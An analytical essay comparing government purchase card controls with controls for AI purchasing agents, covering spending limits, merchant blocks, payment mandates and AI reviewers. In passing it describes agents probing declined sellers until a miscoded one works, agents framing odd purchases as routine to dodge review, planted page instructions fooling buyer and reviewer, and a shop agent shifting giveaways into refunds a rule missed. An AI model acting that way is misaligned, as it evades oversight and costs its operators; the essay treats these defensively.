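The federal government showed in 2025 what happens when limits are far too low. President Trump's executive order of February 26, *Implementing the President's "Department of Government Efficiency" Cost Efficiency Initiative* (2025), froze employees' government credit cards for 30 days, except for disaster relief and other services that agency heads considered critical. The order also called for a central system to approve purchases, according to E&E News' *Trump credit card freeze has caused Interior ‘chaos,’ watchdog says*.

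The Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the cost-cutting initiative associated with Elon Musk, canceled thousands of cards and cut the limit on others to $1, which left those accounts open but useless for almost any purchase. The Washington Times (2025) reported that by late March, DOGE had reviewed 55,587 purchase cards and 501,798 travel cards and restricted more than half of them. It planned to review about 4.6 million cards.

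Routine work stopped quickly under the $1 limit. *DOGE's $1 spending card limit touches everything* (Natanson, Davies and Lamothe, 2025), which drew on records and interviews with more than two dozen affected employees, reported disruptions to purchases ranging from dumpster pickups at national parks to liquid nitrogen for military research. Fortune (2025), citing the Washington Post, reported that Defense Department researchers had trouble getting materials for experiments on helmets and body armor. Genealogy services that help identify soldiers killed in past wars got an exception.

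At the Department of the Interior, employees struggled to pay bills. A volunteer at a wildlife refuge in Wisconsin told reporters for E&E News' *‘The hatchet’* that it was difficult to keep the lights on without the cards. Ivanova (2025) reported in *Elon Musk’s DOGE slapped a $1 limit on government credit cards* that federal workers could not do their jobs. These accounts show that the exemptions failed to cover many ordinary needs, but they don't show how much work stopped across the government, because journalists went looking for people with problems.

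The savings from the restrictions are much less clear. Musk presented the restrictions as a saving for taxpayers, but the March tally counted cards rather than dollars. Canceling an unused card reduces the risk of theft but not current spending. Refusing to pay for a dumpster pickup saves money only if the park can do without it. If the park pays later, or a contracting officer has to place the order instead, the government may spend more.

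Three later audits cannot show whether the restrictions reduced misuse. GAO's *DOGE WALL OF RECEIPTS* (2026) examined the savings that DOGE claimed from ending contracts, grants and leases, and found that it had overstated the lease savings by more than $80 million, but the audit did not cover charge cards. *U.S. Department of Labor's Purchase and Travel Card Risks* (Nicolosi, 2026) reported a "very low" risk rating for the year to September 2025, which includes almost five months before the freeze. The Transportation audit of September 2026 covers only purchases made before the freeze.

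A more careful agency would have started with unused cards, because closing them reduces exposure without stopping anyone's work. The Army already requires its coordinators to review every year whether each account is still needed, and tells them to close accounts with no activity for more than six months or record why they should stay open.

### Choosing the amount

An operator can compare the cost of a limit that is too high with the cost of one that is too low. Suppose a fleet of agents usually spends about $4,000 a day. It needs more than $5,000 on 25 days a year, but never more than $8,000. The operator is deciding between a daily cap of $10,000 and one of $5,000.

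The lower cap would reduce the loss from a runaway fleet by up to $5,000. If this happens once every two years, the lower cap would save at most $2,500 a year. But it would also block legitimate purchases on 25 days a year. If each of those days costs the company $200 in delays and staff time, it loses $5,000 a year, so the $10,000 cap is better. If the fleet ran away twice a year, the lower cap would save up to $10,000 a year and be the better choice.

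The operator won't know these numbers exactly at first. It can start with a low cap, record every legitimate purchase the cap blocks, and use those records to decide when to raise the cap. A person should be available to approve exceptions quickly. The 2025 restrictions were disruptive partly because the new limit was far below cardholders' normal spending, and many cardholders had no quick way to get an exception for legitimate purchases.

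The right limit also depends on the buyer's job. The Postal Service, which sets its own card rules, raised its limit from $10,000 to $25,000 in April 2024 to support work on its buildings, according to USPS OIG's *Controls Over Purchase Card Facility Repairs*. An agent that orders office supplies doesn't need a limit high enough for building repairs.

### Where limits relied on the cardholder

A bank can enforce a limit on a single purchase or a month's total by refusing any charge above it, and this works just as well for AI agents as for people. But in purchase card programs, the limit on a single purchase also depended on cardholders not splitting orders and on people buying slowly.

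Monthly limits often relied on cardholders' restraint as well. Shea's figures imply that the average purchase card account spends about $2,600 a month. A cardholder with a $10,000 limit who spends $2,600 stops without reaching the limit because the office needs nothing more. An agent with the same limit that keeps reordering the same goods could spend the full $10,000. A sensible limit for an agent is therefore closer to what the task should cost than to what a trusted employee could be allowed to spend.

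An operator can also lose the separation between cardholder and program coordinator by accident. Stripe's guide includes a command that changes a card's monthly limit, and any agent with the necessary access key could run it. The agent should be able to request a higher limit, but only a person or a separate system that the agent can't control should hold the key.

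## Restricting sellers and goods

A cardholder whose only control is a $400 limit can spend it at a hardware store or in a casino, so agencies also restrict the kinds of seller where a card works. The bank enforces this by checking the seller's merchant category code, so the control doesn't depend on the buyer's honesty. But it fails if the code is wrong or nobody has set up the block, and it can't detect what the buyer bought.

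### How a category block works

The seller's bank, not the agency or the agency's bank, assigns the code based on the seller's main business. According to the Army's *Merchant Authorization Controls (MAC)*, the agency's bank stores a set of codes for each card account and checks the seller's code against that set before approving a charge.

A program coordinator can use a blocklist, which stops purchases under the listed codes, or an allowlist, which permits purchases only under the listed codes. An allowlist is safer when categories change. In 2015, Citi's *New Merchant Category Codes Provide Additional Audit Detail* told coordinators that new codes were coming but that it might take some time for the appropriate sellers to receive them. Until a seller's bank updates the seller's code, a blocklist that relies on the new code won't stop purchases there.

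The Army's bank blocks 27 merchant category codes, including those for gambling, dating services, massage parlors, wire transfers, cash machines, tax payments, court fines and religious organizations. A second group of codes is high-risk but not automatically blocked, and the Army can customize the blocks on these. The Army's *Internal Management Controls* also requires coordinators to tailor each cardholder's permitted categories to that person's past purchases.

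Cardholders sometimes have a good reason to buy from a blocked seller. Suppose an Army office needs to rent a church hall for a training day, and the bank declines the charge because the church's merchant category code is blocked. The cardholder sends the local coordinator the church's name and address, the exact price, the expected date, a justification, and an account of the search for another venue. A more senior coordinator must approve the request before the local coordinator opens the category on that card. The cardholder then asks the church to run the charge again, and the local coordinator restores the block afterward. A data-mining system also opens a case on the purchase.

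If the coordinator forgets the last step, the card keeps working at every seller in the category. A similar problem arises when the bank declines a legitimate purchase because the seller has the wrong code. The cardholder asks the bank which code the purchase needs, and the coordinator can then permit that code on the card. The purchase goes through, but the seller's code is still wrong and the card now works at more sellers.

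### Evidence that blocks fail

Auditors have published failure rates for approvals and delivery checks, but there seems to be no comparable figure for category blocks, only examples and recommendations.

In 2002, GAO searched the Army's card data for suspicious sellers and found a purchase of escort services. The Army now blocks charges from dating services. A similar block would have declined the first dating-site charge by the postmaster in GAO's 2008 review, provided that the sites were coded as dating services.

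Agencies were adding blocks by then. Government Executive's *Taking Charge of Cards* (2003) reported that the Department of Homeland Security had blocked nearly 30 categories. But a block in an agency's policy isn't always in the bank's system. GSA's summary of a 2016 audit at the Department of the Interior includes recommendations to verify that the codes were accurate and that the accounts had the appropriate restrictions. These recommendations suggest that the auditors didn't fully trust the existing settings.

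The most recent examples come from the Defense Department, whose inspector general found about $500,000 of worrisome spending on government credit cards in fiscal year 2023 that nobody had noticed (Stars and Stripes, 2025). It included withdrawals from casino cash machines, charges at bars during the Super Bowl, and purchases in the video game Roblox. A third of program supervisors were not using the data systems available to them. The cash withdrawals suggest that at least some of these were travel cards, which have different rules, so the case is weak evidence about blocks on purchase cards. But it does illustrate a weakness in the codes, because a cash machine inside a casino may have the code for cash machines, in which case a block on gambling alone would not stop the withdrawal.

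An agency could measure part of the failure rate by taking a year of settled charges, picking out those with blocked codes, and checking whether each had an approved override. This would reveal blocks that were missing or never restored, but not miscoded sellers, because their charges carry codes that aren't blocked. To find those sellers, someone would have to check their names or websites.

### Why a general retailer passes

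Even a perfect block restricts only which sellers a cardholder can use, not which goods they can buy there. A department store has the same code whether the buyer wants printer paper or perfume. At an Army medical center in Georgia, GAO found two frauds, each worth tens of thousands of dollars, in which cardholders bought jewelry, clothing and other items for themselves. Blocking jewelers might have prevented some of these purchases, but it would not have stopped cardholders from buying jewelry at a department store.

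Agencies can't just block general retailers, because employees buy too many legitimate things there. One alternative is to allow the charges and review them afterwards. The University of Colorado's card office, for example, counts variety and department stores among the risky merchants it targets for review.

A bank that could see every item on a receipt would still approve some improper purchases. The same Army review describes an office in Massachusetts that spent $2,400 on L.L. Bean parkas for ten civilian employees. An agency may buy coats for official use, but this purchase was improper because the office did not treat the parkas solely as government property for that purpose.

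### Spending power and authority

Category blocks and dollar limits restrict a buyer's spending power, which is what the payment system allows the buyer to do. An organization can easily assume that these controls also define the buyer's authority, which is what the organization has given the buyer permission to do.

Auditors call the five vendor deals in the 2026 Transportation audit, worth $14,706 in total, "unauthorized commitments" because the employees who made them had no authority to buy. Bureaucracy Times reports that in one deal, a Federal Highway Administration employee signed a contract for staff workshops, and a colleague later sent the invoice to a cardholder. At the Federal Aviation Administration, representatives of the chief counsel's office hired a vendor to transcribe depositions and forwarded the invoices after the work was done.

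Card controls probably could not have prevented these purchases. They averaged under $3,000, the sellers were ordinary, and the cardholder who eventually paid was authorized to buy things. The vendor had already done the work by then, so refusing to pay would have punished the vendor for an employee's mistake.

Federal rules provide a remedy called ratification, in which an official with the necessary authority reviews the deal afterward and decides whether to approve it. None of the five commitments had gone through it. The inspector general warned that such deals could lead to violations of the Anti-Deficiency Act, which forbids agencies from committing money that Congress has not provided.

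According to GSA's summary, the 2020 audit had already recommended that the department state in its guidance that cardholders can't use their cards to pay for unauthorized commitments without appropriate documentation. The five cases come from fiscal years 2023 and 2024, so if the department did add this statement, it didn't prevent them.

An AI agent can have the opposite problem, where it has enough spending power to make a purchase but no authority to make it. *AI Agents Put Corporate Card Spending Rules to the Test* (PYMNTS, 2026) gives the example of a company that approves a renewal with a named supplier, and an agent that finds a cheaper quote elsewhere. If the approved renewal costs $4,800 and the other seller charges $4,200, the cheaper purchase is under the limit. Both sellers probably have the same category code, so the bank would approve it.

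The company appears to have saved $600, but it may have chosen the first supplier because somebody had checked its security, or because the contract includes support. A low price is also an obvious way for a dishonest seller to attract an agent. An operator who wants an agent to compare prices should decide beforehand whether the agent may switch sellers or only report what it finds.

Agents can also make unauthorized commitments like those at the Transportation Department. An agent with an email account can order goods on credit or agree to a subscription without using a card. The vending agent that sold $50,000 of store credit for $1,000 didn't need any spending power to do so. One defense is to tell suppliers in writing that the company accepts invoices only with a purchase order number, and to deny the agent access to the system that issues those numbers. This gives honest suppliers a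 reason to check for a number before they start work.

### Category locks and lists of approved payees

A category lock on an agent's card works like the Army's allowlist. Stripe's guide gives the example of an AI travel agent whose card works only for airlines and hotels. The operator can make the lock much narrower than an agency could for a person. A maintenance cardholder may need hardware, plumbing and electrical suppliers in the same week, but an agent sent to buy one set of tools needs only one category. The operator can create a different card for the next task.

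Before turning on a lock, the operator can test it against past purchases. Suppose a company made 2,000 legitimate purchases last year and 1,940 of them came from sellers in 12 categories. A lock to those 12 would have declined the other 60, or about five a month. If each takes a person ten minutes to resolve, handling them would take ten hours a year. The company should also count how many of the 1,940 came from general retailers, because the lock barely limits what can be bought from them.

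A list of approved payees is stricter and would stop the agent from buying the $4,200 renewal, because the cheaper seller isn't on the list. The hard part is recognizing the seller. In Stripe's sample data, the operator's note on the card lists the permitted merchant as "supplier_acme", but the charge comes from "Acme Supplies". The note doesn't block charges by itself, so the operator's server has to match both names to the same company and decline charges from anyone else.

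This also means the restriction can fail unnoticed. If the server answers too late and the card's standing rules cover only the amount and the category, the card can be used with any supplier in the category, even if only one is approved. An operator can test for this by switching the server off and attempting a small purchase from an unapproved seller.

Someone other than the agent also has to decide which sellers get onto the list. The agent can propose a new seller, but it must not be able to add one. PYMNTS reports that 57 percent of surveyed chief financial officers require two approvals or a confirming phone call for outgoing payments. With agents, it makes more sense to apply this scrutiny to new sellers than to every purchase. If a company makes 1,000 purchases a month from a list that grows by ten sellers, a 15-minute check of each new seller takes two and a half hours, while the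 same check on every purchase would take 250 hours.

A single-use card limits a wrong choice of seller to one charge and makes a stolen card number nearly useless. But it doesn't restrict which sellers the agent can pay. For sellers that support it, Stripe can turn a card into a payment token for one seller, which combines the two restrictions. On other websites, the agent still has to enter the card number.

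### Mandates in Google's payment protocol

A mandate can restrict the price, the seller and the goods at once. The most closely studied design is Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2). *Beyond the Mandate* (Aviv, Gandh and colleagues, 2026) describes version 0.2, which Google released in April 2026. Version 0.1, from 2025, was mainly for purchases that the user approves on the spot. Version 0.2 also covers purchases that an agent makes while the user is away.

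When the user is present, an AP2 purchase works as follows:

1. The agent fills a cart, and the seller signs a record of the checkout.
2. An approval screen shows the user the details.
3. If the user agrees, the system signs two mandates. The checkout mandate proves to the seller that the user approved this purchase. The payment mandate proves the same to the companies handling the payment.
4. Both mandates contain a hash of the seller's record, which is a short string of characters calculated from its contents. If anyone changes the price or the goods, the hash no longer matches and the payment fails.

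When the user plans to be away, they first sign "open" mandates that set limits, such as a maximum price and a list of permitted payees. When the agent finds a purchase, it uses its own key to sign "closed" mandates for that exact checkout. The seller and the payment companies are supposed to reject a closed mandate that falls outside the limits in the open one. The open mandate also identifies the agent's key, so another agent can't use that mandate.

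In this second arrangement, the limits on the agent depend on what the open mandate contains. A mandate to spend up to $400 at either of two hardware suppliers would stop the agent from buying from a third, but unless the mandate also identified the tools, the agent could buy a barbecue instead. A product number is better than a description because software can check it exactly.

| Tool | Stops a cheaper, unapproved supplier? | Stops a barbecue from an approved hardware store? |
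|---|---|---|
| Category lock | Only if the supplier has a different code | No |
| List of approved payees | Yes, if the server recognizes sellers correctly | No |
| Single-use card | No, but the supplier gets only one charge | No |
| Mandate | Yes, if it names the payee | Yes, if it identifies the goods |

Marketplaces weaken both payee lists and mandates. Aviv and colleagues point out that a single marketplace identity can conceal the smaller merchant that supplies the item. An operator who approves a marketplace as a payee therefore approves all its merchants, much as an agency that permits purchases from department stores permits everything they sell.

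### What the security analyses found

Three analyses published in 2026 tested whether mandates work as intended. The earliest, *Zero-Trust Runtime Verification for Agentic Payment Protocols* (Lan, Kaul and colleagues, 2026), simulated attempts to use a mandate twice or apply it to the wrong merchant under version 0.1. The standard checks on signatures and expiry dates stopped none of these attempts, but adding two more checks stopped them all.

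The perfect scores follow almost directly from the setup, since the first verifier had no check for either problem. The speed of the additional checks is more informative. They took about 3.8 milliseconds on average, even at 10,000 transactions a second.

Aviv and colleagues cataloged 48 threats in version 0.2 and rated eight of them high-risk in at least one type of system. No complete public system was available, so they built their own and demonstrated all eight there. In their clearest example, a user wants one camera for no more than $50 but ends up signing authority for up to $80 with no restriction on the payee. The seller then charges $80 for the same camera. Every signature is valid, and the user saw and approved the higher limit.

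The mandate's protection against later changes didn't help here because the damage occurred before the signature. The example also shows the danger of leaving out a restriction, since an open mandate in AP2 without a payee list doesn't limit who gets paid, just as a card with no category settings works everywhere. A safer design would refuse any open mandate without a payee list unless the user explicitly chose to omit the list.

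Aviv and colleagues propose that the approval screen show the true maximum, indicate when there is no payee restriction, and reject a maximum above the user's original limit. They also want fixed rules outside the language model to decide when to ask the user again. An ordinary card limit is another remedy. If the camera purchase had drawn on a single-use card with a $50 limit, the bank would have declined the $80 charge whatever the mandate permitted.

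The third analysis, *A Formal Analysis of Agent Payment Protocols* (2026), covers more protocols. Jiang, Yu and colleagues modeled AP2 and three others in Tamarin, a program that searches possible sequences of messages for one that breaks a stated rule. They reproduced 46 cases that mostly involved known problems and found 40 new ones, ten of them in AP2. Each time, they added the missing check to the model and confirmed that the rule now held.

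These findings concern the protocols' rules and software kits, and a company that uses them may have added its own checks. But some of the problems appear in working software. The researchers reproduced five of the 13 new findings about x402, a protocol for paying over the web, in all three implementations they tried. In a test of another protocol, the Machine Payments Protocol, delivery failed after a payment went through, and a simple retry led to a second payment. Stripe supports this protocol for agents, so operators who use it should make sure that a retry can't trigger another payment.

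Jiang and colleagues' most relevant finding for a payee list is that AP2's software could accept a different merchant in place of the approved one when the merchants' records lacked a stable identifier. Requiring a verified identifier for every merchant fixes this. They reported their findings to the developers, and several of the problems were still under investigation or repair when the paper was published.

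| Problem in AP2 | Status in the 2026 analyses |
|---|---|
| Someone uses a mandate twice | Version 0.2 added defenses. Aviv and colleagues still rate the risk as medium before a company adds its own protections. |
| A payment mandate pays for a different checkout | Version 0.2 ties the mandate to one checkout, but Jiang and colleagues found that the software can skip the check if the calling program doesn't request it. |
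| The wrong merchant passes as an approved payee | Jiang and colleagues verified a fix in their model and reported the problem. |
| The user signs broader authority than intended | Aviv and colleagues propose a fix, which whoever builds the approval screen has to add. |

An operator who adopts AP2 should therefore ask the supplier which version it uses and whether its software makes the optional checks. Relying on the mandate alone would be unwise until these problems are fixed.

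### Which restrictions work better on agents

Like dollar limits, category blocks and payee lists work on AI agents just as they do on people, but they can be much tighter for agents. A cardholder whose card is declined may lose an afternoon, and an agency that causes too many such failures will come under pressure to loosen its blocks. An agent loses only a few seconds and can ask for help, so its operator can start with one approved seller and add others only when a task requires them.

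Restrictions on goods improve the most when an agent replaces a cardholder. Nobody can compare a cardholder's items with the request until the receipt arrives. When an agent shops at a store that provides a signed record of the checkout, separate software can compare every line with the request before the payment goes through. The software should read the seller's record directly, because the agent's summary may be wrong. But this check wouldn't have caught the Army's parkas, which became improper because of what people did with them.

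The federal process for overriding a block on a seller works less well for agents. The Army asks the cardholder to explain why only the blocked seller will do, and a cardholder who lies on the form risks discipline. A language model can write a plausible justification for almost any purchase at no risk to itself. The person who approves the exception should therefore check the facts independently and permit only the one seller and amount, instead of opening the whole category. The permission should expire automatically so that nobody has to remember to restore the block.

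The second is the assumption that a buyer will give up after a decline. Suppose 1 percent of the sellers in a forbidden line of business are miscoded as a harmless one. A person who tries three of them has about a 3 percent chance of finding one where the card works. An agent that treats each decline as an error and moves on to the next seller might try 200, which raises the chance to 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 87 percent. The operator can prevent this by freezing the card after three declines on the same task until a person reviews what the agent was trying to buy.

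## Approving purchases and checking delivery

Agencies rely on people to check whether an office needs what it is buying and whether the goods arrive, because spending limits and seller restrictions can't show either. They try to make sure that no single employee does all the checking. Under this arrangement, called separation of duties, one person requests the goods, another buys them, a third approves the payment, and someone other than the buyer receives the goods. The federal standards that GAO applies in its audits divide the work slightly differently, into authorizing, recording, reviewing, and handling the goods, but follow the same principle that nobody should control every key step.

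The Washington State Office of Financial Management's *Internal Control Basics Purchase Card Case Study* illustrates the idea with an invented agency of four employees, two of whom hold purchase cards. Each cardholder ordered their own card, set their own spending limit, and signs for their own deliveries. One of them, the fiscal analyst, pays both bills. He takes his colleague's word that her receipts match her statement because he has known her since high school. Nobody steals anything, and both cardholders take care to follow the purchasing rules, but the answer key lists 12 faults. The agency could fix most of them without hiring anyone by having its director and deputy director take on approvals and card administration.

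Agencies have not always kept these jobs separate. The Agriculture Department cardholder who wrote about 180 checks totaling $642,000 to a boyfriend was also a purchase card program coordinator, responsible for overseeing cards. Separation also weakens when a supervisor wants the purchase. At NASA, a cardholder bought two iPods at his supervisor's request, supposedly to store official data. The supervisor had them engraved with his own name and kept songs and videos on them. Approving officials are usually cardholders' supervisors, so when a supervisor requests a purchase, there may be nobody in a position to refuse it.

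### Goods that only the buyer saw

In a 2008 review, GAO estimated that 34 percent of purchases lacked evidence that someone other than the cardholder had received them. The test was lenient, since GAO accepted anyone else's signature or initials on an invoice, a packing slip or any shipping document. In 2006, it had estimated a failure rate of 63 percent at the Department of Homeland Security.

Goods may have arrived even when a signature is missing, so GAO also checked for the goods themselves. It picked 1,058 items that were valuable or easy to steal, got serial numbers from agencies and sellers, and asked for photographs or other proof that the agencies still had them. The agencies could not account for 458 of the items, which together had cost more than $1.8 million.

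That is 43 percent of the items, but GAO did not choose them at random, and one Army purchase raised the percentage sharply. The Army had bought 16 sets of server equipment, made up of 256 items, for over $1.5 million. It sent no serial numbers, and photographs of only one set. Without that purchase, 202 of 802 items were missing, or 25 percent. GAO treated all missing items as lost or stolen, although the Army servers could well have been in use.

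The smaller cases look more like theft. A Navy cardholder spent $2,200 at a computer store on 19 items, including five iPods and two monitors, and the Navy could later find only a $150 printer. Everyone involved had transferred by then. In another Navy purchase, the cardholder, the approving official and the requester all said they did not remember the iPod listed on the receipt.

Having someone other than the buyer confirm delivery can also expose purchases of things that never existed. In 2019 a prosthetics representative at the Houston veterans' hospital pleaded guilty to conspiracy after creating purchase orders for fictitious goods and services and paying for them with a government card. An approving official with only the paperwork would have seen an order and a matching charge, while a storeroom clerk would have seen that no goods had arrived.

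### Approval by habit

A postmaster charged dating services to his purchase card for 15 months, averaging about $75 a month. His monthly statements showed no other charges, yet the Postal Service approved and paid every statement. The approving official had only a line or two to read each month, so overwork can't explain the approvals.

GAO wrote in its summary that he faced no disciplinary action. Later in the report, it added that he was also under investigation for viewing pornography on a government computer, and that he lost his position over this second case but could stay on sick leave until he retired. The two statements are consistent if the Postal Service punished him only for the pornography.

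Approving officials have missed much larger sums. A subcontractor that fitted tires for the Forest Service charged one card 91 times between July 2005 and March 2006, for about $115,000. The 2006 charges were unauthorized, and the agency couldn't confirm the earlier ones. Neither the cardholder nor the approving official noticed for nine months. The bank accepted disputes only within 60 days, so the cardholder could recover just $39,000.

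Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) hospitals have to buy drugs from one contracted distributor when it can supply them. The VA Office of Inspector General's *Audit of Pharmaceutical Purchases Made Outside the Prime Vendor Contract* (2026) sampled 350 of the roughly 660,000 card purchases that hospitals made outside that contract in the year to March 2025. In 83 percent of cases where the distributor had agreed to carry the drug, staff could not show that they had tried the distributor first.

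VA OIG concluded that approving officials generally did only cursory reviews. The detail supporting that conclusion comes from one official, who described checking that a purchase was for a drug, came from a familiar seller, and cost the right amount. One interview is weak evidence about officials in general. But few officials could have reviewed purchases much more thoroughly, because staff had no record of comparing prices for 93 percent of open-market purchases.

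Software could make all three of that official's checks. Judging whether the hospital paid a sensible price is harder. It sometimes plainly overpaid, as with one drug that cost $382 on the open market and $14 under the contract. But the auditors could identify only about $458,000 in possible savings from the 246 drugs they priced, and those savings depended on the distributor having the drugs in stock.

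A pharmacist at VA's purchasing center reviewed many hospitals' purchases together. In April 2024 he noticed that hospitals were paying $42.91 for a product whose equivalent cost $19.96 under the contract, and he told them in his weekly email. Switching would have saved about $3,800 on one week's orders. An official who isn't a pharmacist and approves one order at a time would be unlikely to notice this.

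The job naturally leads officials to approve purchases out of habit. If 2 percent of purchases are improper, as GAO estimated in 2017, an official who approves everything unread will be right 98 percent of the time and will seldom hear about the improper purchases.

### How many purchases one official can review

Some approving officials have too many purchases to review properly. Bureaucracy Times' *Nineteen Officials Are Supposed to Watch $864 Million in Prosthetics Purchases* (2026) describes a risk assessment that VA's inspector general published in September 2026. VA generally limits each approving official to 25 card accounts, or 40 for prosthetics. Nineteen of its 788 prosthetics officials exceeded the prosthetics limit. Between April 2025 and March 2026, those 19 were responsible for about 923,000 purchases worth $864 million.

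If the 19 officials shared the work evenly, each had about 48,600 purchases to review in the year, or 190 per working day. An official who did nothing else in an eight-hour day would have had about 2.5 minutes per purchase. The work was surely divided unevenly, so some officials probably had less time.

| Approving officials at VA | Purchases per official per working day | Minutes for each, with no other work |
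|---|---|---|
| 19 prosthetics officials over the limit of 40 accounts | 190 | 2.5 |
| 115 other officials over the limit of 25 accounts | 26 | 18 |
| All 3,871 officials, if they shared the work equally | 6 | 76 |

VA therefore has enough officials in total, but some of them have far too much of the work. It can't simply spread the purchases evenly, because a useful reviewer has to know what the office needs.

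The limit is also a poor measure of workload because it counts accounts rather than purchases. After the card restrictions of 2025, the number of VA cards fell by 26 percent, while the number of purchases fell by only 4 percent and spending rose by 5 percent. The average card was therefore used for about 30 percent more purchases, and an official's review work could grow by the same proportion without the official ever exceeding 40 accounts.

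The inspector general did not find that any of these prosthetics purchases were improper. The team analyzed summary data, not individual transactions, so the workload is only a reason to review the purchases.

Heckman (2026), in *VA’s contracting crackdown gave some staff hours to do hundreds of reviews*, reports that VA's watchdog found the department had generally complied with the requirements for terminating contracts, despite the strict deadlines. But a department can follow the termination procedure and still cancel the wrong contract.

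### Which agent purchases a person should see

The same arithmetic applies if a company's AI agents make 1,000 purchases a day. A reviewer who spends six hours a day on approvals, at five minutes each, could handle 72 of them, or about 7 percent. At the prosthetics officials' pace of 2.5 minutes each, the share would rise to 14 percent. Approving all 1,000 at five minutes each would take 14 reviewers.

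The company should start with the largest purchases. If the agents' spending is as concentrated as federal card spending was in GAO's 2008 review, a reviewer who approves the 30 largest purchases each day covers almost half the money spent and has time for 42 more purchases.

Most of those 42 should be purchases with some warning sign, such as a new seller, a price well above the last one, or a second order for something that arrived last week. The reviewer should choose the rest at random, because otherwise the company would learn nothing about the purchases that its own rules classify as safe. Twelve random purchases a day give the company a new sample of 300 every 25 working days.

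Fixed software has to select which purchases need approval. An agent that makes this choice itself can avoid review by describing an odd purchase as routine, and it can do so without intending to deceive, because it misunderstood the task.

Many purchases don't need individual approval. GAO accepted blanket authorizations for routine purchases as long as an approving official reviewed the purchases later. An operator could likewise approve up to $300 of printer toner a month from one named seller, so the reviewer can focus on other purchases.

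None of this helps if the reviewer approves by habit, as the postmaster's reviewer did. An agent's requests may make the habit worse because they arrive steadily, look alike, and come with fluent explanations. If one purchase in a thousand is bad, a reviewer who sees 72 a day would see a bad one about every 14 working days.

An operator can measure how often reviewers catch bad purchases by planting some in the queue and blocking any that the reviewer approves. Planting two each working day gives 100 tests in ten weeks. If the reviewer catches 70, the true catch rate is probably between 61 and 79 percent, so approval is stopping most bad purchases but far from all. Reviewers should know about the tests, because that gives them a reason to read carefully.

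Reviewers can spot a wrong size or quantity if the approval screen shows the original request beside the seller's own record. A reviewer who sees only the agent's summary has to rely on it, much as Washington's fiscal analyst relied on his colleague's word when he paid the bill.

### When one AI agent checks another

An AI reviewer could read all 1,000 purchases in a day, so it is an obvious substitute for 14 people, but it may not provide separation of duties.

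Two employees who want to steal together must both risk punishment, and the one who suggests it also takes the risk that the other may report it. Two copies of one model can let a bad order through without colluding or being dishonest, because they can make the same mistake. Say an office asks for 12 boxes of gloves, and the seller lists them in cases of ten boxes. The buying agent overlooks the word "case" and orders 12. The reviewing agent, running on the same model, sees that the quantity matches the request and approves the order. The office gets 120 boxes.

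This affects how much a second check is worth. Suppose the buyer gets 2 percent of purchases wrong, and the reviewer misses 10 percent of errors in a general test. If the reviewer's mistakes are independent of the buyer's, then 10 percent of 2 percent, or one purchase in 500, ends up wrong. But if the two share a blind spot that covers half of the buyer's errors, the reviewer misses all of those and a tenth of the others, or 55 percent altogether. About one purchase in 90 then ends up wrong, more than five times as many as the operator expected.

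Anthropic's office shop is the best-known trial of such an arrangement. Its "CEO" agent, which granted most requests for leniency, was also told not to allow profit margins below 50 percent. Anthropic found that after it introduced the CEO, discounts fell by about 80 percent and the number of items given away halved, but the number of refunds tripled. The shop seems to have partly replaced discounts, which the margin rule covered, with refunds, which it didn't. Anthropic also improved other parts of the shop in the same period, so the CEO may not account for the whole fall in discounts.

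Two agents also provide no separation if they share the same access. PYMNTS's *How CFOs Are Building Approval Controls Finance Agents Can’t Break* (2026) warns that an AI system able to create vendors, approve invoices and release payments combines under one identity what decades of financial controls have kept separate. The buyer and the reviewer need different access keys, not just different names, so that the buyer can't approve purchases and the reviewer can't make them.

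### Whether the reviewer should be a different model

The case for using a different model as the checker is fairly strong. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025) tested how well language models judge solutions written by themselves, by models from the same family, and by models from other families. Models tended to accept wrong answers from themselves and from models in the same family, and the more a checker resembled the model that wrote the solution, the more wrong answers it accepted. Strong reasoning models gained the least from checking their own work and the most from checks by models from other families. The comparison of pairs used 12 models, the three smallest from each of four families, so the size of the effect may not carry over to the large models that companies would trust with money.

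Having a model check its own work has some value. *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (2026) measured how well such checks separate a model's right answers from its wrong ones, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. On a set of school science questions, Qwen-7B, a small model, scored 0.886 by checking itself. A simpler method, which used only the probabilities the model had assigned to its first answer, scored 0.753. On questions built around common misconceptions, the simpler method did better. This is roughly what one would expect if self-checking catches slips but not misconceptions the model has learned, since the model would repeat those when checking.

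The main evidence against relying on a second vendor is that different companies' models also share errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared the wrong answers of hundreds of models. When two related Llama models both got a question wrong, they gave the same answer 97 percent of the time. But a Google model and one from the company Writer, which have no publicly stated connection, did so more than 99 percent of the time. The overlap was greater among more accurate models. Better models make fewer errors, but a second good model may be least likely to catch the ones that remain.

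A direct comparison also gave mixed results. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026) tested ten ways of reviewing a model's work and gave each a score combining how many real errors the reviewer found with how many of its complaints were justified. The three best methods all used a second model, but the top score was 32.3 percent, against 28.6 percent for a method without one, and chance could easily explain the gap. A lightweight second model did no better than ordinary self-review. The choice of second model seemed to matter more than simply using a different model, since the two outside models scored 8.3 points apart, but that result was also statistically uncertain.

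I would still choose a different model as the reviewer if it is about as capable as the buyer. It costs little more, and the evidence that models judge their own mistakes too leniently is stronger than the evidence against this. But the top score was only 32 percent, so no operator should rely on an AI reviewer alone, whichever company made it.

None of these experiments involved purchases, so an operator should run its own. It could collect 200 real mistakes by its buying agent, mix them with 200 correct purchases, and count how many of the mistakes each candidate reviewer approves. A general accuracy score is a poor substitute for this test, since *When Does Verification Pay Off?* found that a checker's accuracy did not reliably predict how much it would improve another model's results.

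Changing what the reviewer reads may help as much as changing the model. Planted instructions on a product page that fool the buyer can also fool a reviewer that reads the same page. A reviewer that sees only the request, the product number, the quantity, the price and the seller's name has far less text that could mislead it. Ordinary software should handle any question with a definite answer, such as whether the product number matches the request, because it can't misread a page the way both models might.

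The operator also has to stop the buyer from resubmitting a refused purchase until it is approved. If a reviewer has a 20 percent chance of approving a bad purchase on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, it has a 67 percent chance of approving that purchase at least once in five attempts. After one refusal, the request should go to a person.

### Who confirms that an agent's purchases arrived

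An AI agent can read the carrier's tracking message, but that shows only that a parcel reached an address. For physical goods, somebody has to open the parcel and check the contents, which the agent can't do. The federal rule on who should do this check needs to change.

The federal rule bars only the cardholder, who might steal the goods, from confirming delivery. When an AI agent does the buying, the employee who requested the goods is the one who might steal them, and the rule's wording would let that employee sign for them. The same person could then request the goods and confirm their delivery, with only software in between. Someone other than the requester should therefore confirm delivery of an agent's purchases, at least for things that are easy to steal, such as laptops, phones and cordless tools. The extra check isn't worth the trouble for items like printer paper.

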